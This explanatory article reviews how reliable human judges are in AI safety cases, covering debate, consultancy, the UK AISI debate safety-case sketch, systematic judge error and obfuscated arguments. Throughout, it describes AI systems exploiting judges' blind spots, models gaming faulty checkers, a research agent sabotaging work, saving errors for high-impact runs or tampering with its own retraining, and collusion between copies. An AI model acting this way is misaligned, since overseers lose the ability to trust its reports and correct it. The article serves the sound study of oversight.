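# Human judge reliability in AI safety cases

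## Why AI safety arguments depend on human judges

In AI safety, human judge reliability refers to how often people reach the right verdict on what an AI system has written or done, and where they go wrong. It matters because several proposals for showing that an advanced system is safe rely on a person, the judge, to read an answer or an argument and decide whether to accept it. If the judge errs too often, or in ways that an AI system can learn to exploit, the safety argument can fail even if every other part of it is sound.

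### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without assessing the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe enough.

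A safety case has four parts. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, the objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as an annual chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No person judges anything that accurately. An argument that relies on human verdicts therefore needs to show how fallible judgments can support a claim that a catastrophe is that unlikely.

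Some safety cases depend little on human judges because they argue inability, using capability tests to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once the system is too capable for that argument, the developer must argue that safeguards would stop it or that it would not use its abilities to do harm. Both claims require someone to assess what the system says and does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 critique, adds that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. It points out that safety cases in older industries accompany a system through its whole life, whereas AI safety cases tend to appear after development, as a justification for deployment.

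### Work that people cannot check unaided

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. Lean, a program that verifies each logical step mechanically, confirmed it the next day. Lean establishes that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes.

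Software such as Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no equivalent can check a claim like "this experiment shows that the model is honest". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that AI safety research involves many tasks of this second kind.

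Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. The general strategy is to turn a hard question into easier ones that a person can answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes giving such judges AI assistants or letting them watch two strong models argue.

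### Where the verdict enters the argument

Safety arguments depend on human judges most directly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce whatever the second one scores highly. The second model is a simulated judge, an AI model trained or prompted to give the verdicts that human judges would give, and it also picks up their mistakes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known safety case that relies on training with human verdicts, and it has to assume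 that those verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough.

A verdict can also check a single output, as when an engineer approves a code change or an auditor reviews an action that an automated filter has flagged. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model this as a contest between an AI system of unlimited power and a person who makes mistakes. In one example, an organiser must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement picked at random exposes the fault with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI system says. With 20 requirements, 60 independent random checks would catch a bad schedule about 95% of the time, provided that the organiser never overlooks a conflict. But if she also sees a nonexistent conflict in 1% of checks, a good schedule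 has only about a 55% chance of passing all 60. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, so the checker's error rate limits how much checking is worth doing.

The last and least visible way safety arguments depend on human judges is that human verdicts serve as evidence about the system as a whole. Developers cannot release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody must decide how much the results reveal about how the model would behave once released. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If each paper halved the odds of scheming and the ten were independent, together they would cut the odds about a thousandfold. If all ten rest on the same wrong assumption about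 how such models work, they may hardly cut the odds at all. A reviewer could correctly approve every paper and still reach a disastrous overall verdict by treating the papers as independent.

### Consultancy, debate and critique assistance

Suppose an AI research agent has written a 4,000-line script that runs 5,000 honesty tests on a new model. The script reports a pass rate of 98%, and the agent claims the script is correct. The claim is false because one function silently drops every transcript above a certain length, and the new model lies mostly in long conversations. The judge, a competent engineer, has half an hour to check the agent's claim.

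In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for a single answer. In most experiments, that answer is wrong half the time. Here the adviser has been assigned the answer "the script is correct". It walks the engineer through the scoring function, which is sound, and shows her a set of passing tests. She may ask questions, but if she asks whether the script counts every transcript, the adviser can reply that it counts every valid one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one person faces one expert they have no reason to trust.

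Debate adds a second AI system that argues for the opposing answer, and a judge picks between the two. The second system tells the engineer that the loading function discards long transcripts. The first replies that the length limit is a precaution and never takes effect. The second then asks her to look for transcript 3,118 in the results, where it is missing. She now has to settle only whether one file appears in a list, and she can do that without reading the rest of the script. This is a leaf question, the small final question that a judge answers after a debate has broken a large question into parts.

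With critique assistance, an AI system points out possible flaws in an output before the judge rates it. Along with the script, the engineer receives criticisms of the dropped transcripts, a badly named variable, and a random number generator with no fixed seed. No one defends the script or argues further for the criticisms, so she has to work out for herself which are true and which matter. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early test of the method, reported that people found flaws in 54% of model-written answers on their own and in 78% with AI critiques.

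*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a safety method. In its zero-sum game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent that trains by playing against a copy of itself should find that honesty wins. Whether the claim holds for human judges is an empirical question that researchers were still testing in October 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

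Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They model the judge as a fast algorithm H that outputs true or false. An unaided judge computes H(q) for a question q. With one adviser, the judge can confirm any claim for which a convincing justification x exists, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent as well, the claim must survive every possible objection y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀, and with enough turns the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and both players have a strong incentive to pick the line that decides the matter.

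However, the argument relies heavily on the assumption that H makes no mistakes. In the formula, even a lone adviser is harmless because H never accepts a justification for a false claim. The engineer might accept one. Irving and colleagues listed among their reasons to worry that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They supposed that debate would work with judges above some threshold of ability, but left open whether people reach it.

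### Random and systematic error

Whether more judges would help depends on the kind of mistake they make. Random errors vary between occasions or judges and tend to average out. If one engineer is tired and another misreads a line, they make mistakes in different places. Systematic errors occur predictably on certain questions, so more judgments do not remove them. Bowkis and colleagues show how a whole field can be wrong together with the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected that error.

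In a hypothetical example, several judges assess 100 claims about research code and decide each one by majority vote. On 95 of the claims, each judge has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The other five involve a bug in a place where engineers rarely look, and on each of those, each judge has an 80% chance of being wrong.

| Judges voting | Error on an ordinary claim | Error on a trap | Error over all 100 claims |
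|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 6.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 5.0% |

Voting eliminates nearly all the random errors, so the overall error rate levels off at 5%, the share of cases that are traps. On those cases, a panel does worse than a single judge, who is sometimes right, because the majority is almost always wrong.

Five percent might be tolerable if the traps came up at random, but an AI system that learns from verdicts does not choose its claims at random. Irving and colleagues saw this on a small scale in an experiment where two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and a simple neural network judged them after seeing only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge's errors were fairly scattered. When a dishonest debater chose some of them, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and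 9, where the judge was easiest to fool. Debate still raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but a dishonest debater could exploit the errors that remained. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI systems trained on human approval to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

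### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, published in May 2026, argue that human judgements enter at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, and that researchers have barely examined how those judgements work. They name five bottlenecks:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
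- too little attention for the volume of work to be reviewed
- weak counterfactual reasoning
- checking that reaches only as far as the judge's own expertise

Psychologists have studied biases in human judgement for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting figure pulls an estimate towards it, and context effects, in which adding an option nobody wants changes the choice between two others. These biases are systematic because they push many people in the same direction. Contested values pose a different problem. Where people disagree about what is good, there may be no ground truth, meaning no known correct answer to score a verdict against, in which case it makes no sense to call a judge accurate or inaccurate.

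Limits on attention already show in ordinary software work. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, which found that AI tools raised the amount of code developers produced by 30% while the average review grew from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Anthropic said in March 2026 that many code changes were getting "skims rather than deep reads", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened otherwise, such as what the honesty score would have been if the script had kept the long transcripts. Scalable oversight mainly addresses limits on expertise, where a judge with unlimited time may still not know enough to see the flaw.

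### Four ways to measure a judge

Reports of judge performance usually give average accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth. The panel of 25 in the table scores 95% by this measure, even though its accuracy on the hardest questions, the five traps, is practically zero. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that limit the average error over a set of tasks and methods that limit the chance of accepting each false claim. The second kind of guarantee is much harder to get but, unlike the first, it still holds when an AI system picks the claim.

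A safety case has to hold even when the adviser is dishonest, so judges' accuracy against dishonest advisers matters more than their overall accuracy. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 74% of the time, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Judges could reach that average by, for example, siding with honest advisers 90% of the time and seeing through only 58% of the dishonest ones.

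A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Michael and colleagues encouraged calibration by scoring judges on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who puts 60% on the wrong answer loses 1.3 points, and one who puts 99% on it loses 6.6, so the best policy is to report what one believes. Their judges were fairly well calibrated in debates, though overconfident when they felt most sure. Calibration can be worse in consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that consultancy tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not they were right.

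Good calibration would let a developer set aside the doubtful verdicts and rely on the rest, but calibration is an average. If the panel of 25 attached 95% confidence to every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 100 claims and still wrong about all five traps. The size of the majority would not identify the traps either, because a typical vote is 20 to 5 both on ordinary claims, where the majority is right, and on traps, where it is wrong.

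## The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case and what it assumes about judges

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI system trained by debate. They argue that this training can keep the system's average error rate at or below a fraction ε, called the error bound, and that the company using the system can tolerate that many errors. They call the work a sketch because much of the evidence it needs does not exist yet, and they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to obtain.

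### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman AI model that helps an AI company with its own research. One copy, the oracle, answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, such as how a computer-use tool should store its context, and let it run for perhaps 12 hours with free use of the machines. It returns something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks to produce. Developers then reset the datacentre. Questions that depend on value judgements are out of scope, and Buhl and colleagues expect people to have fewer systematic biases about technical questions.

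The safety case focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking data or putting false claims in its paper. The oracle would need a separate argument, covering risks such as persuasion and blackmail of staff. Developers therefore train the agent by debate and keep training it during deployment. Debaters argue over whether each action was the right next step, a simulated judge decides, and developers update the model every k steps. The test for the final paper is stricter. A checker model debates it n times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

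Repeating the debate, like adding judges to a panel, helps mainly against random error. If the judge wrongly passes a flawed paper 20% of the time, independently in each debate, the paper has a 0.03% chance of passing five debates. If the flaw lies in a blind spot, where the judge passes it 95% of the time, that chance is 77%.

### From a verdict to the claim of safety

The argument has four key claims:

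1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a somewhat larger figure, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The safety case relies on human judges in its second claim. People's verdicts on leaf questions set the standard for a simulated judge, which decides the debates whose rewards train the agent. Developers then use the agent's error rate to calculate the risk of harm. Continued training during deployment and the final check on the paper both depend on the same source of verdicts. No later step compares people's verdicts with the truth, so none would reveal that people are predictably wrong about some kind of question.

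The first claim makes the judge's weaknesses matter more. It requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters have not missed a strategy that would have earned a high reward, such as pointing out a flaw that neither mentioned. Nobody yet knows how to get this evidence. Debaters that had tried every such strategy would also have tried any that win by fooling the judge.

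### The computation that debate imitates

Debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, so Buhl and colleagues cannot support the second claim by marking the agent's answers against an answer key. Instead, they compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that is too large to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and puts the leaf question at the end of each path to a simulated human judge. If each claim splits into five smaller ones and the splitting goes ten levels deep, M needs nearly ten million verdicts, while a debate needs only one because it follows a single path through the same tree.

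The second key claim therefore has two parts. The trained debaters must give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers must be true for most tasks, even after small disturbances. The main threat to the first part is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaws neither debater can find in a reasonable time. The sketch relies on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, to make such arguments lose. The second part depends on three further claims: that breaking claims into parts is a good way to reach the truth, that small changes in the probabilities that go into M don't change its output, and that the judges' verdicts are accurate (C4.5 in the sketch).

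M depends on accurate verdicts because they are its only source of facts. Take the honesty-test script from the previous section. Its correctness might rest on 100 smaller claims about its functions, all true except the claim that the loading function keeps every valid transcript. If engineers reliably assume that a length limit does no harm, they will judge that claim true. M then receives 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, and outputs that the script is correct. A flawless debate would reach the same conclusion, because its purpose is to reproduce M. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes debate rules that might withstand such errors.

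### Whether random errors wash out

Buhl and colleagues set random error aside because it "should wash out over the course of training". They give no evidence for this, but several groups have since tested the idea with automatic checkers, the programs that mark an AI model's mathematics or code during training. None of these experiments involved human judges or debates, but they are evidence about how a model learns from faulty verdicts, whatever their source.

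Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the outcome turns on a single number, J, which is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model of training, the proportion p of wrong answers to a given question changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. As long as J is above zero, p shrinks towards zero, and noise only makes it shrink more slowly. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over. An engineer who accepts 80% of correct claims and 30% of false ones has a J of 0.5, which is good enough. On the trap questions of the previous section, where each judge is wrong 80% of the time, J is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. On those questions, training would teach the model to give the wrong answer.

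Real training runs also have to stop at some point, and they often penalise the model for moving far from its starting state. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower the final score. In one study, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while a different model collapsed at 30%. In another study, which used a fixed training length and such a penalty, random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The claim that random errors average out is therefore roughly right under favourable conditions, and a developer would have to show that its own training meets them.

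Systematic errors did much more damage in a controlled experiment reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately broken checker. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", a model learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", which fits easily in front of a correct solution, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Mistaken rejections were far less harmful. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, because the models learned to get around the language test.

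The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how training turned out. Egashira and colleagues first had the checker accept near misses on either side of the right answer, and performance levelled off below its potential. When they had it accept near misses on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers but the outcome was worse, apparently because all the remaining errors pushed the model in the same direction. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely repaired the cases that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Developers could not do this with open research questions, where no perfect checker exists.

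### Bounding systematic error

With random error set aside, the claim that verdicts are accurate depends on two claims about systematic error. The first, C5.1, is that human judgement has bounded systematic error, meaning there is a known limit to how often people are predictably wrong. The second, C5.2, is that the simulated judge copies people faithfully, also with bounded systematic error.

For C5.1, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates, in which people judge questions with known answers and researchers score the verdicts. They raise three doubts about this evidence themselves:

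- **D6.1:** nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough.
- **D6.2:** accuracy in a field such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, may not carry over to fields where they cannot.
- **D6.3:** in those other fields, researchers can look for unreasonable verdicts and known biases, but people may have biases that nobody has identified.

D6.1 is harder than it looks, because judges who get few leaf questions wrong can still get many debates wrong. Suppose that 50 different arguments lead to the same false conclusion, each with its flaw in a different leaf question, and that judges are predictably wrong about 1% of leaf questions, scattered at random. The chance that judges would miss at least one of the 50 flaws is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A debater able to find an argument whose flaw judges miss could then win about 40% of the debates it should lose.

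Results about judges may not carry over from one field to another (D6.2), or even between questions within a field. Commenting on the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted to an online forum, the researcher Wei Dai worried that debaters would, by accident or on purpose, lead judges to kinds of questions they had never considered. The judges might then answer in confusion or need a very long time to think. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate strays too far from the questions people usually get right, but accepted that such a protocol would be uncompetitive if too many important questions lay outside that range. Trial debates have the same limitation, since they measure judges on the leaf questions that today's debaters reach, and stronger debaters may reach others. Gupta and Joshi describe a case of this with an AI checker that had no answer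 key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking grew stronger.

On unidentified biases, Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research than in other fields, but they still expect reasoning failures and cognitive biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn, in *Confirmation Bias*, that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

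C5.2, the claim about the simulated judge, relies on a different kind of evidence. Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned that the judge model might scheme by deliberately misrepresenting what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing its capacity for deception and strategic reasoning to show that it is incapable of scheming. In the forum discussion, Buhl added that the judge could be much weaker than the debaters because it needs only human-level ability in a narrow field.

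That evidence doesn't cover a simpler failure, in which a judge model is wrong without scheming. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, an AI judge favored answers that opened with a stock phrase such as "Thought Process:". After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of that phrase. A test for deceptive ability would have missed this problem. To support C5.2, developers would also need to compare the simulated judge with real people throughout training, on the outputs that training produces.

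### When errors cluster

The fourth key claim links an error rate to a risk of harm. Buhl and colleagues argue that effective sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, in a single run, and propose calculating how likely the agent is to reach Z. Because they cannot tell where the judge fails, they treat every error as if a hostile and highly competent agent had chosen it.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent errs on 1% of them, and Z, the number of errors needed to cause harm, is 30. If errors are independent, a run has 10 errors on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. A company that ran the agent once a day would expect one harmful run in about 13,000 years. Suppose instead that one run in 20 has a 20% error rate and the rest have no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but the bad runs have about 200 errors each, so harm occurs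 in 5% of runs, or about 18 times a year.

| How the errors fall | Average error rate | Runs with at least 30 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every run, independently | 1% | 0.00002% |
| 20% in one run in 20, none in the rest | 1% | 5% |
| 5% in one run in five, none in the rest | 1% | 20% |
| Exactly 30 errors in one run in three, none in the rest | 1% | 33% |

The bottom row is the worst case. A developer who knows only the average cannot rule out harm in a fraction nε/Z of runs, where n is the number of actions per run. Here that fraction is a third. The developer could bring it below one in a million from the average alone only if ε were under three in 100 million.

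Judges' systematic errors are a likely cause of such clusters. Each run works on one research question, and if judges misunderstand that area, the agent may make the same kind of mistake all day without losing a debate. Retraining does not help, because it rewards whatever the judges accept. A scheming agent would also have reason to save its errors for a run where they could do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by proposing a probability distribution over ε instead of a single value. However, to capture the risk, the distribution has to describe how the error rate varies from run to run, and average accuracy in trial debates does not measure that variation.

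Errors may also add up across runs. At 10 errors per run, three runs would reach the threshold of 30 if their errors served the same goal. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this by isolating the runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. The judges' blind spots also carry over between runs, even if the reset works.

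### Why the stakes must be low

An average error rate is useful only where a few mistakes can't be disastrous. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always acts as intended, to grow no faster than ρk√T. This guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

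Christiano's argument assumes a perfect training objective. Buhl and colleagues suggest that with imperfect judges, the bound on loss over T decisions becomes ρk√T + ρε′T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the first term, due to slow adaptation, grows tenfold. The second, due to wrong verdicts, grows a hundredfold, because retraining towards the same verdicts never corrects them. If k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, ignoring constant factors, and the judge-error term is larger after that.

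Low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome either. Christiano warned that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes a version of this in which each answer from an AI research assistant both looks and is reasonable, yet over many questions the model steers developers away from a line of research. Judges who assess answers one at a time would find no wrong answers.

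In the forum discussion, Buhl called the low-stakes part of the sketch its weakest. She said it gave too little weight to the possibility that the deployment set-up would break down because the agent persuaded someone to relax it or tampered with its own retraining. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, the fourth key claim fails by definition, and the third fails too because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues offer the hope that, in such settings, people may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones. That seems plausible for unintentional errors, but less so if the system selects its errors for their effect.

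### Judging one small part of a debate

One commenter on UK AISI's post asked why developers should not just have people supervise the system directly, if the safety case assumes good human input anyway. Buhl replied that judges in a debate are shown flaws that a superhuman system has found, and that recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it. Buhl added that judges assess "only a single subclaim", because the debaters pick out the part of the argument that decides the outcome. The assumption about judges is therefore weaker than it first appears, since the engineer only has to be right about one missing transcript rather than the whole script.

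Another commenter expected superhuman debaters to end up competing to manipulate the judge. Buhl was also unsure, but thought that breaking arguments into parts favours honesty, because a debater can lose on one inconsistency and cannot hide it among many other claims. The sketch itself contains a counterexample, in which a debater uses a term in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense in another. The claim that the script counts every valid transcript might be true only if "valid" means "below the length limit", while the claim that the valid transcripts represent the model's behaviour might be true only if "valid" means "correctly recorded". Each claim passes on its own, and a judge who sees only one of them cannot notice the switch. Some debate protocols let a debater cross-examine the opponent about such inconsistencies, but the one in the sketch does not.

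A year later, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, three of the sketch's four authors, returned to the question with Bowkis and were more doubtful. They point out that some of the small questions are still matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much one can learn from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model about whether a new system is scheming. Breaking up the problem still helps if such questions are easier to judge than the original one, but they consider it unknown how often this is true in safety research. They also argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine the answers when these are probabilities that depend on one another, as in their example of the ten papers that share an assumption.

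## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate makes a judge's job easier only if the debaters lead her to a small question she can answer. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because the cube displaces its own weight of water. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who did not understand it.

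The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It first used workers from an online marketplace as judges, then switched to capable, motivated people who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. From then on, the team looked for ways debates failed and changed the rules to prevent those failures, rather than estimating accuracy.

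### How the dishonest debater won

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question, and judges lost track of which objections he had answered. He could also break the problem down in a misleading way early on, after which every claim he made might be true. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

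This made the disputes narrow, but it also made the outcome depend more on wording. A debater can rarely define a concept that is new to the judge precisely in 250 characters, so the dishonest debater could wait to see which claim was attacked and then interpret it in the most convenient way. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from when the claim was made. The copy does not know which part of the argument was later disputed, and if its answer conflicts with the opponent's current position, the judge sees the conflict. AI systems are easy to copy, and for human debaters the researchers suggested using teams of two instead.

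Barnes and Christiano list further repairs in *Debate update*, including a new rule for scoring probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The new rule scored debaters by how much probability they had put on what turned out to be true, so the dishonest debater loses heavily in the other two cases.

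### False arguments that nobody can refute

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published, to illustrate a problem that no rule fixed. The honest debater says that the number is not prime, and backs this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it is prime. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If the debate keeps splitting the range, the judge ends up checking a tiny part of it and almost always finds, correctly, that it contains no factor.

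Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But as far as they could tell, they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer. The mistake is either in the subclaim or in the step from it to the answer, and neither debater knows which. If he keeps defending each part by splitting it in the same way, after ten rounds the mistake could be in any of about a thousand places.

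The debate safety case has to rule out obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot locate the false step. A more accurate judge does not solve this problem. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, the honest debater can only guess which step to challenge. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge examines a true step and correctly accepts it, so the dishonest debater wins.

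Judges also cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. The underlying difficulty is that experts often know things through concepts a layperson lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose short computations may become impossibly long when someone writes them out in steps that people can judge.

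The discovery also weakened the theoretical case for debate. The original game could settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters had unlimited computing power, and cross-examination extended this to a larger class, NEXP. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly the problems for which a single adviser can supply a short proof that the judge checks using random sampling.

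### Two experiments in which debate did not help

Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but they preferred physics questions because these forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts. Researchers at New York University and elsewhere went back to texts, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. The questions have known answers, and anyone who has read the story is an expert compared with someone who has not.

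In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with up to three supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, for a total of roughly 13,000 judgments on the released questions. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong answer passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

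Judges therefore benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. Debaters could also exploit judges' habits. Each additional quotation made judges 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it accompanied, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of respondents said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges do better when they see each side answer the other. It added written counter-arguments, gave 16 judges up to five minutes per judgment with the story at hand, and let them abstain. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%,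 a difference that was not statistically significant.

A larger reward for abstaining cut wrong answers to about 13% in both groups, while abstentions rose to about 20%. Some judges had told the researchers that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers suspected that the result arose because some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to honest disagreement. Bad writing does not seem to explain it, since they rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

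### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues (2023) gave judges no direct access to the story, a setup known as information asymmetry. Nineteen people, most of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

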